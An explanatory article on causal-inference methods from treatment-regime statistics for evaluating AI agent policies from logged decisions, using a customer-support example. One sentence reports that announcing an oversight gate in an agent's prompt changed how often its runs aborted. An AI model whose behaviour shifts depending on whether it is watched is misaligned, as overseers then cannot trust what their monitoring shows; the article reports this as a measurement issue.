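# Lessons from dynamic treatment regime statistics for learning from logged decisions

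## What a log of past decisions can show about a new policy

A dynamic treatment regime is a sequence of decision rules for treating a patient over time. Each rule maps everything known about the patient so far, including earlier treatments and responses, to the next treatment. Long-term anticoagulation after a stroke is a common example. Doctors monitor how quickly the patient's blood clots and change the dose when the reading leaves its target range, so the dose depends on earlier readings. In HIV care, the rule may be to start antiretroviral drugs once the patient's count of CD4 cells (a kind of immune cell) falls below some threshold. Since the 1980s, biostatisticians have worked on estimating how patients would fare under such rules using only records of what doctors happened to do.

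Developers of AI systems now face the same problem. A company that wants an AI agent to handle customer support or write code often has a large log of how people or an earlier model did that work. It would like to train the new agent on the log, or use the log to estimate how well the agent would do. But the log only records the results of the decisions that were made, and the developer wants to know what would have happened if other decisions had been made instead. Machine learning researchers call a regime a *policy*, and they call estimating one policy's performance from data that another policy produced *off-policy evaluation*.

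### A small support log

A hypothetical log of 1,000 customer-support tickets records two staff decisions on each ticket. Staff first choose between a quick fix and a full diagnosis, choosing each for half the tickets, effectively at random. They then see whether the problem persists, which happens in 60% of cases after a quick fix and 30% after a full diagnosis. Next they decide whether to escalate the ticket to a specialist, and they do so for 80% of the persisting problems and 20% of the fixed ones. At the end, the customer gives a satisfaction score between 0 and 1.

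| First action | Result | Second action | Tickets | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick fix | Persists | Escalate | 240 | 0.6 |
| Quick fix | Persists | Don't escalate | 60 | 0.3 |
| Quick fix | Fixed | Escalate | 40 | 0.9 |
| Quick fix | Fixed | Don't escalate | 160 | 0.9 |
| Full diagnosis | Persists | Escalate | 120 | 0.6 |
| Full diagnosis | Persists | Don't escalate | 30 | 0.3 |
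| Full diagnosis | Fixed | Escalate | 70 | 0.9 |
| Full diagnosis | Fixed | Don't escalate | 280 | 0.9 |

Average satisfaction over the whole log is 0.738. A manager proposes escalating a ticket if the problem persists and leaving it alone otherwise. How satisfied would customers be if staff always began with a quick fix and then followed this rule, and how satisfied would they be if staff always began with a full diagnosis instead? Nobody at the company has worked this way consistently, but staff's escalation decisions matched the rule on 800 of the 1,000 tickets.

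### Histories, policies and values

L₁ is what staff know when a ticket arrives, A₁ is their first decision, L₂ is what they learn next, A₂ is their second decision and Y is the final outcome. In the example, L₁ is empty and L₂ is whether the problem persists. The *history* at a decision is everything recorded before it, so H₂ = (L₁, A₁, L₂). A policy d is a pair of functions, where d₁ maps H₁ to a first decision and d₂ maps H₂ to a second.

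A policy is static if it ignores what staff learn along the way ("full diagnosis, then always escalate") and dynamic if it responds to what they learn. This small example has eight policies, because each of the two first actions goes with four possible ways of responding to "persists" or "fixed". The count grows very fast as decisions are added. The textbook *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2024) uses an HIV study in which doctors decide every month for five years whether to treat. That gives 2⁶⁰ static policies, not counting the dynamic ones that respond to CD4 count.

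The *logging policy* is the policy that produced the log. Here, it is the staff's practice of starting with a coin toss and then escalating at rates of 80% and 20%. Machine learning researchers also call it the behavior policy. The *propensity* is the probability that the logging policy takes a given action after a given history. The *target policy* is the policy someone wants to evaluate.

Statisticians use *potential outcomes* to define the performance of a policy nobody followed. For each ticket, Y(a₁, a₂) is the satisfaction that would have resulted from actions a₁ and a₂, whether or not staff took them. L₂(a₁) is what staff would have learned after a₁. Y(d) is the satisfaction that would have resulted if staff had followed policy d from start to finish. The *policy value*, V(d) = E[Y(d)], is the average of Y(d) over all tickets.

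Every support ticket has four potential outcomes Y(a₁, a₂), one for each pair of decisions (a₁, a₂), and the log contains only one of them. Collecting more tickets in the same way would still leave the other three unobserved for each ticket, so using the log to learn about them requires a set of assumptions.

### Three assumptions

*Consistency* means that the logged outcome is the potential outcome under the logged actions. In symbols, if A₁ = a₁ then L₂ = L₂(a₁), and if also A₂ = a₂ then Y = Y(a₁, a₂). Consistency fails when one label covers different actions. For example, if "full diagnosis" in the log means an hour with an experienced engineer, but the new AI agent's "full diagnosis" is a three-minute script, the log has no information about the script.

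*A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Wang and Tom, 2026) lists a companion condition, that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome. The support desk could easily violate it. Staff escalated 470 of 1,000 tickets, and the proposed rule would send the specialists 600 after quick fixes. If the specialists are already stretched, the extra work might lower the 0.6 that customers reported after escalation.

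*Sequential exchangeability* is the demanding one. Among tickets with the same history, those that staff handled one way and those they handled the other way must be alike in how they would have turned out under any given sequence of actions. With ⊥ for "is independent of" and a bar for "given", the condition has two parts, one per decision:

(L₂(a₁), Y(a₁, a₂)) ⊥ A₁ | L₁

Y(a₁, a₂) ⊥ A₂ | L₁, A₁ = a₁, L₂

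The same condition is also called "sequential randomization" or "no unmeasured confounding". It holds by design if somebody randomized each decision with probabilities that depended only on the recorded history. In any other log, it is an assumption about what the decision-makers knew. Dawid and Didelez (2010), in *Identifying the consequences of dynamic treatment*, describe a statistician studying a doctor who has private information about the patient. The doctor's choice of treatment is then related to the patient's prospects in ways the recorded variables don't capture, so patients who look identical in the data are not comparable. The same problem arises when a support worker escalates a case because the customer sounds angry and nobody records the anger. Hernán and Robins stress that no test on the log can rule this out, so the analyst has to judge how much such hidden information could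 matter.

The first line of the condition covers L₂(a₁) and Y(a₁, a₂) jointly because evaluating a dynamic policy requires more of the data than evaluating a static one. In one of the textbook's examples, an unrecorded clinic visit influences both a patient's first treatment and the later CD4 reading, which is a noisy measurement with no effect of its own on health. The data are still enough to work out the value of "always treat" or "never treat", but not of "treat when the reading is low", because nobody can tell how often the reading would be low under the new policy.

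*Positivity* is the requirement that the logging policy sometimes takes the action the target policy calls for, after every history the target policy would lead to:

if history hₖ can arise under d, then P(Aₖ = dₖ(hₖ) | Hₖ = hₖ) > 0

If staff had never escalated a persisting problem after a full diagnosis, the table would be missing a row, and any estimated value for a policy that escalates in that situation would depend on a model's extrapolation. The support log doesn't have this gap, since its smallest propensity is 0.2. Gaps are much harder to check for when the history is a long conversation.

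### The g-formula

Under these assumptions, the value of a policy d follows from quantities in the log. For tickets with initial information l₁, the policy assigns the first action a₁ = d₁(l₁). Once staff see l₂, it assigns the second action a₂ = d₂(l₁, a₁, l₂).

Start with the first decision. Exchangeability makes the tickets that really received a₁ representative of all tickets with the same l₁, and positivity ensures that such tickets exist. So

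E[Y(d) | l₁] = E[Y(d) | l₁, a₁]

Now divide the tickets that received a₁ by what staff saw next. By consistency the L₂ in the log is the L₂(a₁) that the policy would have produced:

E[Y(d) | l₁, a₁] = Σ P(l₂ | l₁, a₁) · E[Y(d) | l₁, a₁, l₂]

where the sum runs over the values of l₂. Within each of these groups, exchangeability at the second decision permits a restriction to tickets that received a₂. Those tickets went exactly as the policy would have had them go, so by consistency their potential outcome Y(d) is the recorded Y. Averaging over l₁ as well gives

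V(d) = Σ P(l₁) · P(l₂ | l₁, a₁) · E[Y | l₁, a₁, l₂, a₂]

with the sum over l₁ and l₂. This is the *g-formula*, with "g" for "generalized". Everything on the right-hand side is a frequency or an average that an analyst can estimate from the log. Tsiatis, Davidian and colleagues, in *Multiple Decision Treatment Regimes*, give a formal proof for the general case of multiple decisions.

The staff's own propensities no longer appear in the formula. The probability of any complete ticket in the log is a product of five factors: the initial information, the first choice, the result, the second choice and the outcome. The g-formula replaces the two factors for the staff's choices with the target policy and keeps the other three. Dawid and Didelez start from this replacement. They assume directly that the other three factors are the same under the old regime and the proposed one, a property they call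 stability, and reach the same formula without potential outcomes. Some readers will find that version easier to argue with, because they can ask directly whether a customer with this history would respond to this action in the same way if somebody else had chosen it.

For the support log the calculation takes two lines. Under "escalate only if it persists",

after a quick fix: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72

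after a full diagnosis: 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.81

In the log, tickets that began with a quick fix averaged 0.684 and those that began with a full diagnosis averaged 0.792. The rule would therefore help a little in both cases, and diagnosing first would help more, by 0.09. "Always escalate" has the same two values as the rule, because escalating a fixed problem changes nothing for the customer. But it would also send every ticket to the specialists, and the satisfaction score does not include that extra work.

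Simply averaging the tickets that happen to agree with the rule gives the same answer as the formula here, but only by luck. Among quick-fix tickets there are 400 of these, and their average is 0.72. Staff followed the rule with the same probability, 0.8, whether or not the problem persisted, so the 400 tickets contain persisting and fixed problems in the right proportions. If staff had escalated half of the fixed problems instead of a fifth, the matching tickets would have included too few of these easier problems and averaged about 0.69. An analyst can correct the proportions by weighting each ticket according to its propensities, which is the other main way to estimate a policy's value.

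With more than two decisions the sum becomes unwieldy, and it is easier to work backwards. The first step averages the outcome given the full history, the next averages that result over the last thing staff learned, and so on to the beginning. Dawid and Didelez point out that this is the backward induction of dynamic programming, a standard technique for planning a sequence of decisions. Each step computes a function called an *outcome model*, or a Q-function in reinforcement learning. It is the expected final outcome given the history, the action and how later decisions will be made.

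### Why an ordinary regression fails

An analyst unfamiliar with the g-formula would probably regress satisfaction on diagnosis, persistence and escalation. In the table, each quick-fix row has a matching full-diagnosis row with the same result, second action and satisfaction, so the coefficient on diagnosis is exactly zero, even though always starting with a diagnosis would raise satisfaction by 0.09.

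The arithmetic is correct, but it estimates the effect of diagnosis with persistence held fixed, not the total effect. With persistence fixed, diagnosis makes no difference, because in this example it helps only by reducing how many problems persist. In *A scoping review of studies using observational data to optimise dynamic treatment regimens*, Mahar, McGuinness and colleagues (2021) call this the "all-at-once" regression and warn that it can lead to poor treatment decisions for this reason.

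Leaving out persistence makes the other half of the analysis wrong too. Escalating all quick-fix tickets would give an average of 0.72, and escalating none would give 0.54, so escalation helps. But in the log, the escalated quick-fix tickets average 0.64 and the rest average 0.74. Escalation looks harmful in this raw comparison because staff escalate the tickets that are going badly.

Persistence is thus a consequence of the first decision and a confounder of the second, since it influences both the decision to escalate and the outcome. Statisticians call this pattern treatment-confounder feedback, and it makes sequential decisions harder to analyze than single ones. The g-formula handles this by comparing escalated and unescalated tickets with the same result, then averaging over how often each result follows the first action in question. These frequencies must be conditioned on the first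 action, as in P(l₂ | l₁, a₁). Using the pooled persistence rate of 45% instead gives 0.765 for both starting actions, and the benefit of diagnosis disappears again.

An example from Shinozaki and Suzuki (2020), *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures*, shows how large these errors can get. They constructed a cohort of 15,000 imaginary people with two successive exposures and an intermediate variable between them. They specified all four potential outcomes for each person, so the right answers are known. The risk of the outcome event under each combination of exposures was as follows:

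| Method | Neither exposure | Second only | First only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True risk | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| G-formula | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Raw group averages | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Averaging over the pooled intermediate variable | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

Exposing people both times lowers the true risk by 18 percentage points. The raw averages show a 12-point increase instead, and adjustment with the pooled variable shows no difference. The g-formula gives the exact answer, but the cohort satisfies the assumptions by construction, so this is not evidence that it would do as well on real records. The failures of the other two methods are more instructive because they occur even with every relevant variable recorded and ample data.

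Mahar and colleagues also describe a second way the all-at-once regression can mislead. Suppose some support problems are harder than others, hard problems persist more often and annoy customers more, and nobody records the difficulty. A problem that persists after a full diagnosis is then likely to be hard, while many that persist after a quick fix are ordinary. Comparing persisting tickets across the two starting actions therefore compares hard problems with ordinary ones, which can make diagnosis look harmful. Statisticians call this collider bias. The g-formula avoids it as long as the hidden difficulty influenced the staff's choices only through what they recorded, because it never compares the two groups of persisting tickets with each other.

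### Origins, and two vocabularies

The problem first came up in factories, and the epidemiologist James Robins described it in 1986 in *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies*, a paper on workers exposed to a harmful agent over many years. Workers in poor health tend to leave their jobs, which ends their exposure. Employment status therefore predicts death and determines later exposure. When past exposure has also affected such a risk factor, standard analyses may underestimate the harm whether or not they adjust for that factor. Robins proposed treating the records as if they came from a randomized trial with the treatment assignments erased. In records of copper smelter workers, his method showed an adverse effect of arsenic on overall and lung cancer mortality that standard methods had missed.

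Robins asked about the effect of an exposure, and work on choosing treatments came later. Murphy, van der Laan and Robins (2001), in *Marginal mean models for dynamic regimes*, considered programmes in which the rules direct the most intensive help to the people with the most severe problems, and staff then depart from the rules on their own judgment. Selection by severity is part of the regime, while the staff's departures are a source of bias. Murphy (2003), in *Optimal dynamic treatment regimes*, then addressed how to use experimental or observational data to estimate the rules that give the best average response.

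Developers who borrow these tools get a well-developed theory with a fairly short record of changing practice. Mahar and colleagues searched the literature in October 2020 and found 63 studies that had optimized a dynamic treatment regime with observational data, 27 of them on HIV. Only 18 of the 63 mainly aimed to answer a clinical question. The rest focused mainly on the methods and used a real dataset to demonstrate them.

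Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with sequences of decisions, developed separately and uses different names for most of the same concepts. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in Modern Biostatistics* (2022) matches the two vocabularies roughly as follows.

| Statistics of treatment regimes | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Treatment regime | Policy |
| Treatment | Action |
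| Patient's changing status | State, or context |
| Doctors' actual practice | Behavior policy |
| Regime under study | Target policy |
| Intermediate or final outcome | Reward |
| Mean outcome under a regime | Value, or expected return |
| Learning from existing records | Offline learning |

Reinforcement learning researchers commonly assume that the current state contains everything relevant from the past (the Markov property), which lets them ignore the earlier history. Statisticians who study treatment regimes usually keep the whole history, because a patient's response to the last drug may matter for the next one even when today's measurements look normal. For a support ticket, keeping the history means that a policy can take into account whether anybody has run a diagnosis, as well as the current status, "problem persists".

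The other difference concerns confounding. Reinforcement learning has often dealt with robots and simulations, where the learning system chose every action using data that the researchers also have. Sequential exchangeability then holds automatically, and many textbook methods assume it without saying so. A log of an AI model's decisions can also have this property if it records the model's full input at each decision. Logs of human decisions seldom do, because people also act on things that go unrecorded, such as tone of voice, memory and hallway conversations. The same software runs on both kinds of log, and its output does not show which kind it was given.

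## Writing down the decisions, the policy and the outcome before analysis

The support table depends on unstated choices about which tickets to include, when a ticket's history begins, what counts as escalating, and when to ask the customer for a score. Epidemiologists make such choices by describing the randomized trial they would run if they could, then looking for each part of it in the records. They call the imagined trial the *target trial* and the exercise *target trial emulation*. *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial* (Hernán and Robins, 2016) lists seven parts of the trial's protocol: eligibility, treatment strategies, assignment, follow-up, outcome, causal contrast and analysis plan.

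Skipping this step can reverse a result. An observational study of hormone therapy found less heart disease among women who used it, but a later randomized trial found more among women assigned to start it. The observational study had compared non-users with women already on the therapy, which left out many women the therapy had harmed early. As Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026) recount in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, researchers reanalyzed the same data, comparing women just starting therapy with women who were not, and found an increase similar to the trial's. Hansford and colleagues also cite a survey of 200 observational drug studies that found at least one avoidable bias of this general kind in over 75% of them.

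However, a good protocol does not correct for hidden information. In *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, Vart (2026) objects even to the word "emulation" because observational records cannot reproduce random assignment or blinding.

### Eligibility and time zero

*Time zero* is the moment follow-up starts. In a trial, participants qualify, receive their assignment and start follow-up at practically the same time. A log has no built-in time zero, so the analyst must choose one and decide who is eligible using only information from before it. Common log filters such as "tickets with a satisfaction score", "sessions of at least five turns" and "runs that finished without an error" break this rule because they select on later events, which the policy may have influenced.

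The same ticket can also qualify more than once, for example each time a customer reopens it. Hernán and Robins accept using the first eligible time, a random one, or all of them, with each starting a new trial. The last option uses more of the data, but the analyst must then adjust the standard errors for the repeated tickets.

Time zero is harder to choose when users pick the moment themselves. Iannelli (2026), in *Event-Time Confounding Under Bursty Human Dynamics*, studied a panel that links people's chatbot use to their web searches. People search more after a chatbot answer, but they often ask chatbots questions in the middle of a busy stretch of browsing. For answers that followed recent browsing, Iannelli placed timestamps at similarly busy moments when no answer had arrived, and found 76% of the same apparent increase in searches. Comparing each answer with moments of similar recent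 activity cut the increase from 2.87 searches per hour to 0.79, though Iannelli could not confirm with any of the checks that this comparison was unbiased. On a support desk, "the customer asks for a human" would be a poor time zero unless the comparison tickets were going equally badly at that point.

### Immortal time

Suppose a different support desk wants to know whether escalating a ticket within three days keeps the customer from cancelling, and that escalation has no effect. The desk has 1,000 tickets. In the first two days, 200 customers cancel before staff have escalated anything. On the third day, staff escalate 200 of the remaining 800 tickets, chosen at random. A quarter of the customers in each group cancel later, 50 of the 200 whose tickets were escalated and 150 of the 600 whose tickets were not.

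The obvious analysis groups tickets by whether staff escalated them within three days. Of the 200 escalated tickets, 50 (25%) ended in cancellation, compared with 350 (about 44%) of the other 800. Escalation seems to prevent many cancellations only because all the early ones were counted in the other group. No escalated ticket could have ended in the first two days, a period epidemiologists call *immortal time*.

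Let C(e) denote cancellation if staff follow the escalation policy. The analyst wanted P(C(e)), which is 0.40, but the grouped data give P(C(e) | still open on day 3), which is 0.25. *Estimating treatment duration effects via clone-censor-weight* (2026) derives the same gap for survival times in a breast cancer study. The direction of the bias depends on what ends a ticket early. If the 200 customers who exited early had done so because their problems went away, the same numbers would make escalation look harmful.

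The bias can be large. Hansford and colleagues describe a study of a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer in which analysts deliberately tried several designs on the same question. The design with immortal time gave a hazard ratio of 0.56, a large apparent benefit. The emulated trial gave 1.12 (confidence interval 0.96 to 1.28), which was compatible with the result of the actual randomized trial.

### Cloning, censoring and weighting

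The three days are a *grace period*, during which staff can still comply with the policy. When a customer cancels on day 1, the ticket is consistent with both "escalate within three days" and "never escalate", so the analyst has no grounds for assigning it to only one of them. *How to estimate the effect of treatment duration on survival outcomes* (Hernán, 2018) gives a three-step solution.

The analyst makes one copy of every ticket for each policy, so the early cancellations now count in both groups. The analyst then censors each copy (stops following it) when it departs from its policy. On day 3 that removes 600 copies from the "escalate" group and 200 from the "never" group. Finally, the analyst weights the remaining copies to represent the removed ones too. Staff escalated a quarter of the tickets still open, so each escalated copy in the "escalate" group counts four times and each unescalated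 copy in the "never" group counts 4/3 times. Early cancellations keep a weight of 1 because they happened before any copy could be removed.

| Analysis | Cancelled, "escalate within three days" | Cancelled, "never escalate" |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping by what happened | 25% | 44% |
| Cloning and censoring only | 63% | 44% |
| Cloning, censoring and weighting | 40% | 40% |
| Truth | 40% | 40% |

Without the last step, the bias changes sign and escalation looks harmful. The weights are simple here because staff escalated at random. On a real desk, they would have to be calculated from the probability of staying on the policy given the ticket's history, and they would correct only for factors recorded in that history.

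Cloning also helps with policies that have no grace period. In the original support log, 160 tickets had a quick fix that worked and no escalation. They are consistent with both "escalate only if the problem persists" and "never escalate", so they can inform the estimates for both. Researchers have used cloning in the same way to compare CD4 thresholds for starting HIV treatment.

A policy with a grace period must also specify when within the window people act. *Grace periods in comparative effectiveness studies of sustained treatments* (2022) distinguishes a "natural" strategy, which leaves the timing as it was in the data, from a "stochastic" one, which fixes a probability of acting in each interval. If staff escalate 20% of tickets on the first day, a ticket escalated that day gets a weight of 1 under the natural strategy, but 0.8/0.2 = 4 under a policy that escalates with probability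 0.8 per day. An AI agent that always escalates within seconds also complies with "within three days", but an estimate based on staff's usual delays does not measure the agent's performance.

### What counts as one action

An AI agent produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so a log of its work could have a decision point at every token, message or tool call. Recent work on training agents mostly uses the larger units. *Let It Flow* (2025) defines an action as everything the model generates up to a tool call or the end of the task, on the grounds that the vast majority of tokens have no effect outside the model. *CAPO* (2026) likewise advances the environment once per complete action.

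These papers chose their units to make training work better, but evaluation also requires the old and new policies to overlap. Moving from tokens to whole messages does not by itself increase overlap, because the probability of a message is the product of its token probabilities, but grouping messages does. A new agent will almost never repeat the old one's exact wording, but the two will often agree if every message that escalates the ticket counts as "escalate". The propensity of "escalate" is then the total probability of all those wordings. Grouping requires a stronger consistency assumption, since a curt escalation and an apologetic one may leave customers with different opinions of the company. A sensible choice is the broadest grouping within which differences between messages should not affect the outcome.

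The decision must also be one made by whoever the policy governs. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with a simulated retail support agent in which the decision was whether to review a tool call before executing it. The agent's proposed call was therefore part of the history, and the action was to review or execute it. The number of decision points varied between runs because a review could change how many calls the agent made afterwards.

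Wang and Tom note that the set of feasible treatments usually depends on what has come before. For example, staff cannot escalate a closed ticket, and an agent without refund permissions cannot issue a refund. The log should record which options were open at each decision. Otherwise an analyst cannot tell whether the logging policy could have taken an action that it did not take.

### Late entries, edits and takeovers

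A history should contain only what was available before the action. This is easy to get wrong in support systems, because staff overwrite fields. If a specialist raises a ticket's severity after an escalation, an analyst who adjusts for the final severity is adjusting for something the escalation partly caused. The log should keep every change with its timestamp, not just the latest value. When a model makes the decision, the log should also keep the model's exact input and a record of anything the software cut to fit the context window.

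Records of human involvement are often kept in a separate file. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes interaction logs, which include people's feedback and their approvals or rejections, from runtime traces of tool use. An analyst needs both, merged in time order. Suppose a model drafts an offer of a refund, an employee changes it to a replacement, and the customer is pleased. The good outcome followed the replacement, so it isn't evidence for the refund. If the target policy is the model together with its reviewer, the action is the message that was sent. If the target policy is the model working alone, the ticket stopped following that policy at the edit, and the analyst should censor it there. The same applies when an employee takes over a conversation. Employees probably step in when a conversation is going badly,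 so dropping those tickets without reweighting the rest would make the model look better than it is.

Oversight can also change the agent's behavior. In *agent-risk* (2026), announcing a gate (a checkpoint on the agent's run) in the prompt led to a higher rate of aborted runs than was predicted by replaying logs from runs without the announcement. The description of the policy should therefore include the prompt and the oversight arrangements.

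### Follow-up, outcomes and abandoned sessions

Every ticket needs the same follow-up window, counted from time zero. If the desk measures satisfaction at closure, policies that close tickets slowly get a longer window than fast ones. The desk also has to measure the outcome the same way after every action. Hernán and Robins warn that doctors who know a woman takes hormones may look harder for breast cancer, which raises the number of diagnoses even if the drug has no effect on cancer. A support desk would have a similar problem if specialists asked for ratings more often than front-line staff. The ranking of policies can also change with the choice of outcome, so a convenient proxy such as "ticket closed" may rank them differently than satisfaction would.

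An abandoned session could mean several things. If the customer gave up in frustration, the session should count as a bad outcome. If the customer left because the answer worked, the outcome is good but may be unrecorded. If the chat moved to the telephone, the rest of the ticket is missing from the log, and the analyst should censor the ticket instead of deleting it, as Hernán and Robins recommend for patients who disappear from an insurance database. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) pads agent runs that end early with null actions up to a fixed length. That is harmless when the final result is known, but padding a lost session would mean treating it as finished.

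### How well published studies report these choices

The 63 studies that Mahar and colleagues reviewed give an idea of normal practice. Inverse probability weighting was the most common method (41%), followed by versions of the g-formula that model each factor (25%) and Q-learning, which fits outcome models backwards from the last decision (16%). Of the 63 studies, 51% described how they handled missing data, 48% how they evaluated their models, 54% how they selected them, and 60% described a sensitivity analysis. Only eight studies covered all four. The review's table shows that these four percentages are the shares of studies that reported each item, although one sentence in the review presents them as the shares that did not.

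*Causal estimation of time-varying treatments in observational studies* (Rop, Maposa and colleagues, 2025) repeats the 51% as a failure rate. Its review covers 68 articles from 2023 and 2024 and a wider range of questions, so the two sets of figures do not form a trend. Weighting was again the most common method, at 64%. A third of the articles did not report how much data was missing, and 95% did not state their assumptions about why it was missing.

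The most relevant review for AI developers may be *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, which covers 79 studies. Treatment strategies, follow-up and analysis plans were the parts of the target trial that the studies most often reported incompletely. Many studies did not state their causal assumptions, especially those that used reinforcement learning.

According to *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions*, the 21-item TARGET checklist is for trials that assign people to parallel groups and for analyses that adjust for baseline confounders. Anyone evaluating a sequence of decisions has to add the decision points and histories. Registering the protocol in advance would also help, but *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* reports that only 35% of emulation studies do this. Hernán and Robins expect analysts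 to revise the protocol as they learn what the data can support. Those revisions are safe if they depend on which fields exist and how many tickets qualify, but risky once somebody has seen which policy is doing better.

### A specification for the support desk

For the original log of 1,000 tickets, a protocol could look like this.

| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Eligibility | Every new ticket in the study period, whatever happened to it later |
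| Time zero | Assignment of the ticket to a staff member, before any action |
| Decision points | At time zero, and when staff record the result of the first action |
| Permitted actions | Quick fix or full diagnosis; then escalate or don't escalate |
| History | Empty at the first decision; first action and its result at the second |
| Policies | Quick fix first or full diagnosis first; in both cases, escalate if the problem persists and not otherwise |
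| Grace period | Three days from the result, with staff's usual timing |
| Assignment | First action effectively random; second action assumed random given the history |
| Follow-up | 14 days from time zero, including for tickets that close sooner |
| Outcome | Satisfaction from 0 to 1 on day 14; 0 if the customer has cancelled; missing if there is no reply |
| Contrast | Difference in policy value, with every ticket handled as the policy requires |
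| Analysis | G-formula, with weights for any censored tickets |

The 0.09 advantage for starting with a diagnosis was estimated for human staff with their usual delays. An estimate for an AI agent that escalates immediately would have to drop the grace period, and the log could support it only if staff had sometimes escalated that quickly.

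## Judging how much unrecorded information could mislead

The support desk's protocol relies on the assumption that staff escalate at random among tickets with the same recorded history, but people seldom decide that way. For example, doctors give stronger drugs to patients who look worse, so patients on those drugs tend to do badly even when the drugs help. Epidemiologists call this *confounding by indication*, because the reason for the treatment (the indication) also predicts the outcome. An analyst can adjust for the reason if it was recorded, but often it wasn't.

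Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, give several examples of decisions affected by unrecorded information. Clinicians rely on what they see at the bedside and hear from patients, and little of that reaches the electronic record. Psychological factors influence judges' bail and parole decisions. In sepsis care, an undiagnosed heart condition can delay diagnosis and therefore antibiotics. Patients treated late are then more likely to have heart conditions, so comparing early with late treatment mixes the effect of the delay with the effect of the heart condition. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, mention hospital patients who move to comfort care. If the records omit the reason, a policy learned from them may reproduce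 the withdrawal of treatment and make unsafe recommendations.

Suppose the support desk's software had never stored whether a problem persisted, but staff still saw this and acted on it. An analyst would get the following results for the 500 tickets that began with a full diagnosis.

| After a full diagnosis | Escalate | Don't escalate |
|---|---|---|
| Average satisfaction in the log | 0.71 | 0.84 |
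| True value if staff did this on every ticket | 0.81 | 0.72 |

Never escalating now looks better in the log, although it is the worse policy by 0.09. Of the 190 escalated tickets, 63% had a persisting problem, compared with 10% of the other 310. The g-formula corrects for this difference if the log includes the persistence column. Without that column, the analyst can't adjust for persistence, and a million more tickets would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

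### Logs of model decisions

There is no hidden confounding if the log holds the model's full input and the model sampled its action at random with probabilities that depend only on that input. A customer's mood may still strongly affect satisfaction, but it could influence the model's action only through text that the analyst also has.

The analyst must then use that text, or the probabilities the model assigned based on it. Reducing a long conversation to a few fields, such as "billing" and "second contact", can reintroduce the confounding, because the model's decision may have depended on something the fields leave out.

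Most deployed systems also involve other decision-makers. A router may send hard questions to a stronger model, and users may switch to that model after a weaker one fails. The stronger model may then look worse than it is because it gets harder questions. This confounds a comparison between the two models, but not a comparison between two actions that one model sampled from the same recorded input.

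Human takeovers are more damaging because an employee who steps in has usually noticed something, and the log rarely includes what it was. The effect of a filter depends on what it reads. Suppose a system writes five drafts and a filter picks the one to send. If the filter reads only the logged text, the model's sampling probabilities are no longer the right propensities, but an analyst who knows the filter's rule can calculate the right ones. If the filter also uses unlogged account data, those data may be a hidden confounder. Namkoong and colleagues warn that even automated policies at technology companies depend on unlogged features, so a developer shouldn't assume that a log is free of hidden confounding just because a machine made the decisions.

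### Limiting how far hidden information can shift a decision

When a log has hidden confounding, no method can calculate a policy's value from the log alone. An analyst can still use *sensitivity analysis* to calculate how wrong an estimate of that value could be if the hidden information had only a limited influence on decisions. A widely used version is the *marginal sensitivity model*, which Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006.

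Let π(a | h) be the propensity of action a after recorded history h, which the analyst can estimate from the log. Let π(a | h, u) be the propensity given hidden information u as well, which the analyst can't estimate. The model assumes that u changes the odds of the action by at most a factor Λ ("lambda") in either direction:

1/Λ ≤ [π(a | h, u) / (1 − π(a | h, u))] ÷ [π(a | h) / (1 − π(a | h))] ≤ Λ

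Λ = 1 means there is no hidden confounding, and Λ = 2 means hidden information can at most double or halve the odds of escalation. Staff escalated 38% of the diagnosed tickets, so with Λ = 2 the probability of escalation for any particular ticket could be anywhere between about 23% and 55%.

The next step turns this limit on decisions into a limit on the policy's value. Tickets with hidden information u are over-represented among those that received action a by a factor of π(a | h, u)/π(a | h), by Bayes' rule. Giving each of them the inverse of that factor as a weight,

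w = π(a | h) / π(a | h, u),

would undo the distortion, and the weighted average of the logged outcomes would equal the average under action a. The analyst doesn't know w, but does know its range. Since 1/π(a | h, u) equals 1 plus the odds against the action, the limit on the odds gives

π + (1 − π)/Λ ≤ w ≤ π + (1 − π)Λ

where π is short for π(a | h). The weights must also average 1 among the tickets that received the action. The bounds on the value are the lowest and highest weighted averages that satisfy both conditions. Bruns-Smith (2022), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, shows how to find the lower one with a simple linear program.

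To apply this to the support log, suppose every satisfaction score is either 0 or 1, so that an average of 0.71 means 71% of customers were satisfied. (In-between scores with the same averages would give the same bounds or narrower ones.) For escalated tickets π = 0.38, so at Λ = 2 the weights lie between 0.69 and 1.62. The best case gives the 29% of dissatisfied customers the lowest weight, and the worst case gives them the highest:

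best case: 1 − 0.29 × 0.69 = 0.80

worst case: 1 − 0.29 × 1.62 = 0.53

The requirement that the weights average 1 narrows the range considerably. Without it, the range would be 0.49 to 1.15, and its upper end would exceed the highest possible score. The same calculation for other values of Λ gives these bounds.

| Largest shift in the odds (Λ) | Always escalate | Never escalate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
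| 1.5 | 0.62 to 0.77 | 0.81 to 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.53 to 0.80 | 0.78 to 0.87 |
| 6.5 | 0.34 to 0.86 | 0.57 to 0.89 |
| No limit | 0.27 to 0.89 | 0.52 to 0.90 |

The intervals begin to overlap near Λ = 1.8. Below that, an analyst would wrongly conclude that never escalating is the better policy. Staff escalated 80% of persisting problems, which is odds of 4, compared with average odds of about 0.61, so the true shift is a factor of about 6.5. An analyst who assumed that hidden information could raise the odds by at most half would therefore have chosen the wrong policy. Even at Λ = 2, neither interval contains the true value.

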